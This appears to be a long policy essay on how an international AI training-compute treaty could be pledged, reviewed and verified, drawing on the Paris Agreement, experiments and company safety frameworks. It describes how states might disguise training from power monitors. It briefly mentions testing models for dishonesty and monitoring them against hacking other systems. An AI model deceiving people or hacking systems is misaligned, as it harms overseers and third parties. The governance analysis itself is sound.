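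Under the Paris Agreement, each state decides alone whether to strengthen its next pledge, and may find that its rivals did not follow. A Montreal Protocol adjustment instead tightens the rule for all the states in a group at once. This removes much of the fear behind the ratchet effect, because no state gets stuck with a generous promise that others fail to match. Industry also helped by developing substitutes for CFCs at a bearable cost. Without those substitutes, the same voting rule might have produced very little.

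An AI treaty could combine this with self-chosen pledges. Each state would set its own first cap. Every six months, a technical panel would estimate how much training efficiency had improved, and all caps would fall by the same factor unless the parties voted otherwise. If efficiency tripled in a year, each half-yearly cut would be about 42 per cent. This would keep pledges from loosening between rounds without states having to reopen them.

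The panel's estimate would be contentious because published figures for efficiency gains differ widely. The frontier states would also have to agree in advance to be bound by a vote. Members of the Montreal Protocol accepted this for a short list of industrial chemicals. The United States and China might accept it for a technical correction to a cap they had chosen themselves, particularly if each kept a veto, but then either country could block the tightening.

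## How reports on training could be checked

Yearly pledges and falling caps will reassure rivals only if governments can tell whether others keep to them. That requires verification, which means checking a party's report against evidence that the party does not control. The Paris Agreement operates with little formal verification because outsiders can estimate a country's emissions without its help, but they know much less about a country's training runs.

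### What Paris reviewers receive

The reports that parties file every two years contain an inventory of greenhouse gases. Officials mostly calculate it by multiplying the amount of each activity by a standard factor. Burning a tonne of hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, for example, so a country that burned 100 million tonnes would record about 240 million. Each party also reports progress on its NDC, and rich countries report the money they gave to poorer ones. Developing countries with limited capacity may report less often or in less detail, but they must explain why and give a date by which they will report in full.

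The experts who review these reports sometimes visit the capital to talk to officials, but they don't take measurements at power stations. Other governments ask their questions in writing and at workshops. The treaty requires the whole process to be non-intrusive and to respect national sovereignty.

Outsiders can check a country's emissions inventory against other evidence. Companies and customs offices record how much coal, oil and gas each country produces and trades, satellites detect large methane leaks, and stations around the world sample the air. In 2018, scientists noticed from air samples that someone was releasing new CFC-11 despite the Montreal Protocol, and others soon traced much of it to eastern China. Estimates for farming and forests are much less certain.

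A training run releases nothing into the air that inspectors could sample. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them.

### One run, from developer to treaty body

Suppose a developer in State A trains a model for 100 days on ten thousand chips. If each chip runs at half its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run takes about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Under rules like those Belfield describes, the developer would tell its own government about the planned run, its security measures, the data centre and the results of its safety tests. A regulator could compare much of this with bills and logs. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use, and Ansari rates these records as usable today,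 although they don't cover a developer's own data centre.

State A would probably tell the treaty body much less, perhaps only the dates, the site, the training compute and which tests took place. The other parties would want to know whether State A described the run accurately and whether it had hosted other runs that it didn't report. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate problems in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Finding unreported runs is harder, because State A will not point reviewers to a run it wants to hide.

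### Finding the data centre

Checks could start with chip sales, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips. Further research could probably identify many of the other owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips in one place, running at half speed, could perform 10²⁷ operations in 23 days.

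Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s (Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity) need about 10 megawatts of power and fit into a fairly small building. A row of cooling towers looks odd on a building that size. An image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Smaller sites are harder to spot because the cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

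The table combines these limits with the time each site would need for a training run at half speed.

| H100s at the site | Power | Visibility without concealment | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | High | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | 23 days | 231 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Low | 231 days | 6.3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very low | 6.3 years | 63 years |

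A site too small for satellites to recognise could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under eight months, so satellites are much more useful for checking a threshold of 10²⁶. But the estimate of how small a site they can recognise comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. If a state hides its facilities, *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though it describes the larger size as difficult to conceal.

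Electricity supply also provides some evidence. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), points out that the power lines to large sites are visible from space. Electricity data are also less sensitive than other intelligence, so states could share them more easily. However, aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock, so inspectors might have to visit a site to confirm what it is used for.

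Developers could also link several smaller sites to train one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret buildings. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Later, chips could confirm their location remotely by answering signals from known servers, since a long delay means a chip may be far away. Ansari cites an estimate that the servers would cost under $1 million over several years, but the chips would need better protection against tampering.

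### How much it computed

A power meter at State A's data centre would show that the site drew 10 megawatts for 100 days. Chips of this type drawing that much power can perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so the run stayed below a cap of 10²⁶. The meter doesn't show how much of that capacity the developer used, or how much of it went into training.

Reviewers could narrow this down by checking how the chips were used over time. Ten thousand chips provide 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. If reviewers can confirm what the chips did for 95 per cent of those hours, the remaining 5 per cent allow only about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at half speed. Over a year, the same unconfirmed share would allow 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still less than 10²⁵. At a site ten times larger, that share would be enough for a substantial secret run.

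Counters inside the chips would be more precise. The H100 already has some, but they were designed to find faults, and the chip's operator could probably manipulate them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure controls on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. A treaty signed in 2027 therefore couldn't rely on them before about 2032.

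### Training or serving users

Training makes a building's electricity use rise and fall about once a second, because in each step thousands of chips calculate at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts, and that needs only two meter readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

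In simulations of eight ways to disguise training, the best one hid it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the detection program still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, a developer using the disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model. A state might accept the extra computation for a very important run. The program has also not been tested on data from a real data centre, and it can mistake other work with a similar rhythm for training.

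Sensors on individual chips pick up more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97 per cent accuracy in using the power draw of a single Nvidia chip to distinguish training from other work. The detector still caught training at least 99 per cent of the time under three of the four methods used to disguise it.

Classifiers like this one learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work an operator had declared, and programmed a monitor to raise an alarm at anything else. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator had tampered with the original recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training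 without any sign of failure. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

Kimpson used one chip and a very small model. At the same false-alarm rate, ten thousand separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to monitor a sample or combine the readings.

### Records and witnesses

A developer's records can show how a particular model was trained. If the developer keeps copies of the unfinished model and a list of the data used at each step, an inspector can repeat a few stretches of training and compare the results. *OVIG* (2026) describes this as more direct evidence than tests of the finished model. But repeating training this way gives statistical confidence rather than proof, and it doesn't show whether the developer also trained something else.

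*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device to find activity missing from the records. The device computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The inspector keeps the hashes and the developer keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the inspector. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Nobody has built the device yet, and the building would still need physical monitoring to make sure no data left by another route.

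Inspectors can also talk to people, which requires no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes measures including whistleblower schemes, interviews and resident auditors. The United States has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and its financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation, whereas a determined state could probably get around today's technical methods. It is also unclear how well the human methods would work, since a state can staff a secret project with a small number of loyal people.

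### The transparency–security trade-off

An inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to harm the inspected state. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. Each side needs a minimum of access before it believes that the other is complying. If that minimum is more than the other can safely give, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

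UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s had to visit sites belonging to the units that protected Saddam Hussein, because those units were also suspected of hiding weapons. According to press reports in 1999, American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those units. American and British aircraft had bombed some of them in December 1998.

An inspector of AI training could do similar damage. Someone who reads the training code can learn the developer's methods, and someone with access to the model weights might copy them. A rival could use a list of data centres to target them with spies or missiles. Even an honest report on a large training run might reveal how far ahead a country is. Power meter readings reveal much less, but they are also weaker evidence that a report is accurate.

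*The Closing Window* describes two unattractive options for states that don't trust any monitoring system. They could show each other everything their chips are doing, or switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. Switching them off protects almost all secrets, but the owners can no longer earn money by serving users.

Confidential computation might allow a better compromise. Some chips contain a secure enclave, an isolated area where approved code can examine a model without showing it to the inspector. The inspector could then learn only that, for example, training compute stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. But as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. China has little reason to trust an American company like Nvidia, and the United States has little reason to trust a Chinese one. Ansari adds that the current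 enclaves on AI chips cannot cover work spread over several chips, let alone thousands. Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the hardware, but according to *OVIG*, they still take too much computation for routine use on large training runs.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. In their design, a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the developer can confirm that only hashes leave the building. The later checks still need a facility that won't leak the developer's data, and Scher and Thiergart consider a data centre that both rivals trust a demanding requirement.

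Third-party evaluators could examine a model and report only the result. They would suit narrow questions, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network. Both governments would have to believe that the evaluators were honest and could keep secrets. The external auditors that American companies have promised to hire might satisfy Washington, but probably not Beijing. The evaluators would also need evidence that the model they tested was the one the reported run produced, and a secure enclave could in principle compare the two.

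These methods mainly help with declared runs. To show that it has no secret data centre, a state may have to open military bases and other sensitive places, and confidential computation doesn't protect what inspectors see there. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which that state cannot refuse. As Scher notes, no member has ever used this right. An AI treaty shouldn't rely heavily on a similar one.

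### Which pledges reviewers could check

| Pledge | Possible now | Needs new tools | Likely to stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Comparing notices with activity at known large sites | Detecting unannounced runs at those sites | Runs at hidden sites |
| Testing | Confirming that outside testers had access, and reading their results | Proving to a rival that they tested the right model | Whether they found every dangerous ability |
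| Security | Site audits by a body the state trusts | Sharing the results without revealing weaknesses | Whether the defences would stop a capable state |
| Cap on one run | Checking whether a known site is large enough to exceed the cap | Confirming what the chips did | Runs spread over hidden sites |
| Cap on national training compute | Estimating an upper limit from chips and power | Separating training from serving users | Work on untraced chips |
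| Suspension at a capability threshold | Confirming that chips at a known site are off | Testing a rival's unfinished model securely | Whether the model had crossed the threshold earlier |

The pledge to give notice of training is the best one to review first, because reviewers can compare a notice with satellite images and power data, and the notice need not reveal anything about the developer's methods. Testing comes next, if the state admits outside testers and the other parties accept their findings. Reviewers can also audit security now, but a state would be foolish to give a rival details of its weak points.

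Checking a cap requires meters and inspectors inside data centres, because satellites show only how large a site is. A high cap is easier to check than a low one. Suspension is the hardest of the six pledges to confirm, because a state can show that it has stopped a run while hiding a test result that should have led it to stop months earlier.

Some states might also want to pledge limits on research into more efficient training, to keep a cap from becoming less effective. Reviewers could not confirm such a pledge with much confidence. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and nobody can reliably find every group of eight chips in the world. Developers need more chips to test whether a method works at large scale, so that part of the research is easier to detect.

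### Whether a non-binding treaty needs less checking

A non-binding treaty arguably needs less verification. A state has less reason to lie about missing its target if it faces no penalty and could have chosen an easier one. Reviewers can also tolerate more mistakes, since a wrong finding doesn't lead to sanctions. This largely holds for climate, where a false emissions inventory from one country does little harm to any other.

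A frontier state that limits its training while its rival secretly continues could lose its lead, whether or not the treaty is binding. Baker and colleagues think states may refuse to hold back unless they can trust that others are doing so too. As an invented example, suppose State A gains 1 if both states hold back and loses 3 if it does so alone. It should then hold back only if it thinks State B is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same.

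Suppose that State A monitors State B's data centres for a day with a system that catches 87 per cent of hidden runs and rarely gives a false alarm, as in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. If the system raises no alarm, State A's estimate that State B is complying should rise to about 88 per cent, which is enough. The treaty's legal status does not affect this calculation. However, a secret data centre would invalidate the result, because the calculation assumes that the monitoring covers every site where State B could train.

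Shallow pledges need less verification, because State A loses little if it gives notice of its training runs and State B does not. In Harstad's model, too, shallow agreements can survive with a much lower chance of detecting a breach than deep ones. A treaty could therefore begin with notification and the checks that exist today, and add caps once reviewers have meters and access.

The Paris rules require reviews to be non-intrusive, so reviewers could not collect evidence from inside a data centre, where most of the useful evidence is. But a state could offer access as part of its own pledge, for example two inspections a year and an independent power meter at every site above 10 megawatts. Its rivals could then make their own caps conditional on that access.

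## What non-binding review does to behaviour

A review under the Paris Agreement can produce questions, advice and published documents, but no penalty. It might still change what governments do. Criticism at a conference may embarrass ministers and make other governments less willing to deal with them. At home, opposition parties, journalists and courts can use a bad review against the government. Officials may learn from having to collect new figures and from seeing how other countries solve the same problems. And a government that is willing to limit itself if its rivals do the same may get some reassurance that they are.

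For AI, reassurance probably matters most. The United States and China already criticise each other constantly, and neither is likely to change its rules on training because the other disapproves. But each might accept a limit if it believed the other was keeping one.

### Players who grade each other

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether a review without penalties changes what people give. In the experiment, 195 students in Magdeburg played in 39 groups of five. As in Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiment on uncertain thresholds, nobody mentioned the climate.

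Each player had five chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each, and could put any of them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool held 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Each chip above 50 reduced the chance of that loss by two percentage points, so a group that contributed all 100 chips was safe. Players also had €19 that they could lose but not contribute.

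Each chip above the first 50 was worth €0.45 to the player who gave it (€0.40 from lower risk plus a €0.05 return) and €2.25 to the whole group. Most chips cost €1 to give, so a selfish player would keep those. If everyone did that, each player would get €14.50, compared with €24 if everyone gave all their chips.

The players first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages, and everyone saw all the figures after each step. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), as German schools do, and the group saw each player's average grade. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

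| When players graded each other | Average proposed target | Lowest and highest group contribution | Average grade from others | Average grade for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 79 | 35–78 | – | – |
| After the pledges | 92 | 54–85 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Between the two contributions | 85 | 30–92 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| After all contributions | 92 | 25–95 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Review clearly raised targets in two versions and raised pledges somewhat in all three. Contributions rose noticeably only when the grades came at the very end. Those groups gave 19 per cent more than groups without a review, which cut the average chance of disaster from 84 to 62 per cent. Even this difference was not quite statistically significant.

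Barrett and Dannenberg found that the effect of review weakened between targets and contributions. Groups under review chose higher targets, and players with a higher target pledged more. But each extra chip a player pledged was associated with only 0.31 extra chips contributed. Players' expectations of others mattered more. Just before contributing, players guessed the average contribution of the rest of their group, earning €1 if correct, and each extra chip they expected was associated with 0.77 extra chips contributed. This fits the idea that review works through reassurance, though the grades raised these expectations only indirectly, through higher targets and pledges.

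A few selfish players could spoil this. The 11 groups that gave at least 75 chips had only one free rider in total (a player who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage). The six groups that gave 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 free riders each, and the other players in those groups cut their contributions once they noticed. A single free rider would make up half the membership of a treaty between two frontier states.

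When players graded each other after the pledges, a high pledge earned a better grade than a low one. At the end of the game, a high pledge earned a worse grade than a low one for the same contribution, because many players who had pledged a lot had given little. A government that expected this treatment might promise less, although the players did not.

The experiment was a hard test for review in two ways. Each group played for money only once, so nobody could improve after a bad final grade, whereas parties to the Paris Agreement report every two years. There were also no voters or journalists. But the players knew exactly what everyone had given, and no government will know that much about a rival's training runs.

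### Pledges that players keep without changing anything

A later experiment let players meet repeatedly. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, had 371 people in Singapore play up to 18 rounds in groups of three. Each player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned 12 units of money for each unit produced, unless a disaster wiped out that round's earnings. The percentage chance of a disaster was the group's total production squared, then divided by 100, so a total of 60 units meant a 36 per cent chance. In theory, selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster, while the group does best if each player produces 19.2 units, with a 33 per cent chance.

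Everybody played the first three rounds without any agreement. In some versions, players then pledged a maximum for three rounds at a time. The group voted on the pledges, and each player then decided whether to join. In some versions, members who exceeded their pledge paid a penalty of 8 for each extra unit. In others, players gave reputation points to their favourite group member at the other's expense, and the experimenters had a tree planted in Indonesia in the winner's name.

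| Version | Average production | Average pledge | Players who joined | Pledges below the player's earlier production | Pledges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Reputation points only | 23.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 25.4 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and points | 23.5 | 25.7 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 26.3 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
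| Pledges, penalties and points | 23.6 | 26.0 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

Most players joined, and nearly all members kept their pledges, but production did not fall. The average pledge was higher than the average production of players who had no agreement. A treaty secretariat that tracked only membership and compliance would have judged the agreement highly successful.

The penalties made members slightly more likely to keep their pledges, but they did not reduce production, because players could avoid them by pledging little or staying out. Players gave fewer reputation points to heavy producers, but a player who lost points did not produce less afterwards. Ambitious pledges earned no extra points, and in the version with points but no penalties, weak pledges earned slightly more.

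The prize, a tree in Indonesia, was small, and governments may care more about their reputation than these players did. But earlier experiments are not much more encouraging. Del Ponte and colleagues describe a 2003 study in which players could express disapproval of each other at no cost. Contributions rose briefly and then fell back, while fines had a more lasting effect. Similar studies found small effects or none.

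The result about weak pledges is harder to dismiss than the one about points. It means reviewers of an AI treaty would need to ask whether a state kept its pledge and what it would have done without one. If the largest run that State A's companies plan is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a pledge to cap runs at 10²⁶ FLOP would not change their plans. The Paris rules forbid official reviewers to judge ambition, so reviewers working under the same rules could not point this out.

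### Criticism from abroad and opinion at home

Foreign criticism may work indirectly, by changing what a government's own citizens want. The political scientists Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested this in survey experiments on national samples of Americans, published in 2022. Criticism from other countries increased respondents' support for complying with the Paris Agreement.

Criticism worked best against a country that had done part of what it promised. It had less effect when the country had done nothing, and even a partly compliant country could weaken the criticism by replying to it. Democrats responded more than Republicans. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries, which is mildly encouraging for a treaty in which China would do much of the criticising.

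These are survey answers, and a change in opinion is several steps away from a change in policy. Shaming hardly moves Republican voters, so a Republican president has less to fear from it. On AI, such a president could also easily reply that the critics want America to slow down so that they can catch up. Public opinion can put less pressure on the Chinese government, which faces no competitive elections. A review that relied on voters would therefore put more pressure on the United States than on China, and the US government would probably notice.

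In a 2022 study, David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg surveyed 829 climate diplomats and scientists. The respondents thought that the countries with the boldest pledges, particularly in Europe, were also the most likely to carry them out, and they attributed this largely to stable political institutions. If they are right, strong pledges come from governments that can bind themselves through domestic law, and international review adds rather little. But the pledges mostly had years left to run, so the respondents may turn out to be wrong.

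### What the Paris compliance committee can do

The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee of twelve experts, which the treaty requires to be non-adversarial and non-punitive. The committee opens a case on its own initiative if a party has not filed an NDC or a required report, or has skipped the session in which other governments question it. It can also examine serious and persistent departures from the reporting rules, but only if the party agrees.

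The committee can then talk to the party, help it approach funds for money or training, and recommend an action plan. If a document is missing, it can publish a finding of fact saying so. It may not consider whether an NDC is too weak or punish a party for missing its target, so its cases concern whether parties have submitted the required documents. Even when nearly all countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new NDCs, the most it could do was state that documents were missing.

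Stronger formal powers might not have helped. The Kyoto Protocol had a compliance body that could impose penalties, but, as Del Ponte and colleagues point out, a country could postpone a penalty indefinitely or withdraw from the treaty.

A committee like the Paris one would be more useful in an AI treaty that began with notification. If State B has pledged to announce every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, a public finding that it had failed to announce one would show that it broke its main promise. The committee would first have to learn that the run existed, so it should be able to open a case on evidence from satellites, whistleblowers or another party, whereas the Paris committee mostly compares due dates with a register.

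### Leaving the treaty

Every government under review can leave. As the Harvard International Review essay notes, President Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement in both of his terms. He announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but it did not take effect until November 2020, because a party could not give notice until three years after the treaty took effect, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. President Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later.

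Both US departures from the Paris Agreement followed a change of president, and neither was caused by a bad review. The prospect of criticism from almost every other government did not prevent either one. Biden could rejoin within weeks because he didn't need a Senate vote, but his successor could leave just as easily for the same reason. No other party followed the United States out the first time, so the agreement survived the loss of one large member.

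In an AI treaty, a notice period would mostly protect the flow of information. The departing state could abandon a non-binding cap on the day it gave notice. But if its binding duties to report and announce training runs lasted another year, its rivals could see what it was doing and adjust their own caps. The extra year of reporting would be useful because a state could complete three successive 100-day runs in that time. However, a state that left in order to train in secret would have little reason to honour those duties.

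### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, unanimously concluded that governments cannot make their NDCs as weak as they like, although they used to assume they could. The UN General Assembly, urged by Vanuatu and other states, had asked the court what international law requires governments to do about climate change.

The court said that a party's discretion over its NDC is limited. The Paris Agreement calls for each NDC to reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", and the court treated these words as a legal standard. A government must use due diligence, which means a serious effort in proportion to its means and responsibility. Its NDC must be able to contribute adequately to the temperature goal, and the government must then take reasonable steps to carry it out. A state could therefore break the law even if it met its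 target, if that target was far too low, although missing an adequate target is still not a breach in itself.

The court also found that customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty, gives states a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. Withdrawing from the Paris Agreement does not end that duty.

The opinion is advisory, and neither the United States nor China accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction. It will probably have the most effect in national courts, where citizens can cite it against their own governments. A technical report on a country's progress can become evidence in such a lawsuit, which gives review some of the force it lacks internationally.

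The court could judge NDCs because the Paris Agreement contains a temperature goal and wording about ambition, and scientists broadly agree on what the goal requires. If an AI treaty had similar wording but no measurable goal, judges would find it much harder to say when a pledge was too weak. Nobody has tested whether the duty to prevent harm covers a training run. Government lawyers have also read the opinion, and may now resist phrases like "highest possible ambition" that negotiators in 2015 considered harmless.

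### The White House commitments of 2023

Companies have made non-binding pledges about frontier AI since 2023, and their record is the closest available evidence on how such pledges work. Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, and support research into risks and social benefits.

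Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept their White House commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

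The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the questions. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten averaged 41. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, while the September group averaged 45. Companies that already worked this way may have been more willing to sign.

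Companies performed worst on promises that were burdensome or hard for outsiders to check. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Eleven of the 16 companies published no evidence of protecting model weights, and none met all three criteria for doing so. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only 17 is consistent with the individual scores it reports. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway.

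The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images. Half the companies didn't make models that produce either, and most of those received their points for that reason. An AI treaty would have the same problem if most of its members had no frontier developers. Those members could all report perfect compliance with a cap on training runs, and no one could tell from the average whether the two or three states with frontier developers had complied.

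Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security might have good reason not to disclose it. Their scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed. They recommend more precise promises that fit each company's business, and a public report after a set period, such as six months, on the steps taken to meet each promise. A treaty could easily adopt both recommendations, and it should also require each state to describe its existing practice on the day it pledges.

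### Company safety policies after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised something closer to a training commitment. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to assess the risks of frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each company would publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considers intolerable and what it will do if a model gets close to them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

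Each company therefore wrote its own rules within a common outline, much as states write their own NDCs. By late 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Publication is the easiest part of the pledge to check, yet the eight suffered no obvious harm for failing to do it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 existing frameworks for SaferAI, a French non-profit, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic's framework highest at 34 per cent and Cohere's lowest at 8 per cent. Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as serious as pausing development. All 12 frameworks scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would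 accept, and seven scored zero for internal audits.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is demanding for such a young industry. It may be fairer to compare each company with its peers. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The companies could learn a lot from each other's frameworks, which are all public, but by 2025 they had mostly not done so.

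Judging whether a company follows its own framework is even harder. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviewers with access to the company, and notes that Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had already promised to commission such reviews.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions and lists passages that got weaker. xAI, for instance, had required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK before release. A later version of its framework refers instead to general criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI gave itself more discretion in a clause on outside evaluation, and neither its list of changes nor its announcement mentioned outside access. Other changes were disclosed, as when one company stated in its published list of changes that it had replaced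 "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models in its high-risk category.

Companies may have strengthened other passages, so these examples don't show that the frameworks got weaker overall. But reviewers clearly need every old version of a pledge as well as the current one. The Paris register keeps earlier NDCs, and an AI treaty could require each state to list every change and say whether it made the pledge stronger or weaker.

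Some of these promises now carry legal penalties. Under California's frontier AI law, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Penalties make it more expensive to break a promise, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. The players in Singapore reacted similarly to penalties.

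### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most important weakening so far was by Anthropic, the company with the highest-scoring framework. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this policy with a new version, and Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

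Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the others would carry on and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It replaced its firm promise, which might have stopped a training run, with published plans for safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

One can read this as a company dropping a promise just as it became hard to keep, or as one admitting that the promise had never made sense on its own. On either reading, the cause was that the old pledge was unconditional, while its value to Anthropic depended on what its rivals did. The company had also signed the Seoul commitment not to develop models whose risks it couldn't contain, which makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. But no body could rule on the conflict, and the other signatories had little reason to complain about a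 competitor giving itself more freedom.

A frontier state would face the same temptation, probably more strongly because its security would also be at stake. That is a reason to make a cap conditional from the start, as in State A's specimen pledge, so that a government under pressure can use the exit it has already described instead of abandoning the whole pledge.

### Reports to the OECD

The Hiroshima process comes closest to an international review. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, began collecting developers' reports on how they apply the code. The developers all answer the same questions on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident reporting, and the OECD publishes their answers.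 About 20 organisations took part in the first round.

The OECD does not verify or score the answers. The system therefore covers the first half of a Paris review, reports in a common format that anyone can compare, but nobody asks follow-up questions on behalf of the other participants. It is probably best at spreading practical ideas. As evidence of compliance, the reports have the same weakness as the company documents that Wang and colleagues used, because the companies supply all the information.

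### The pledges of autumn 2026

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, and to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

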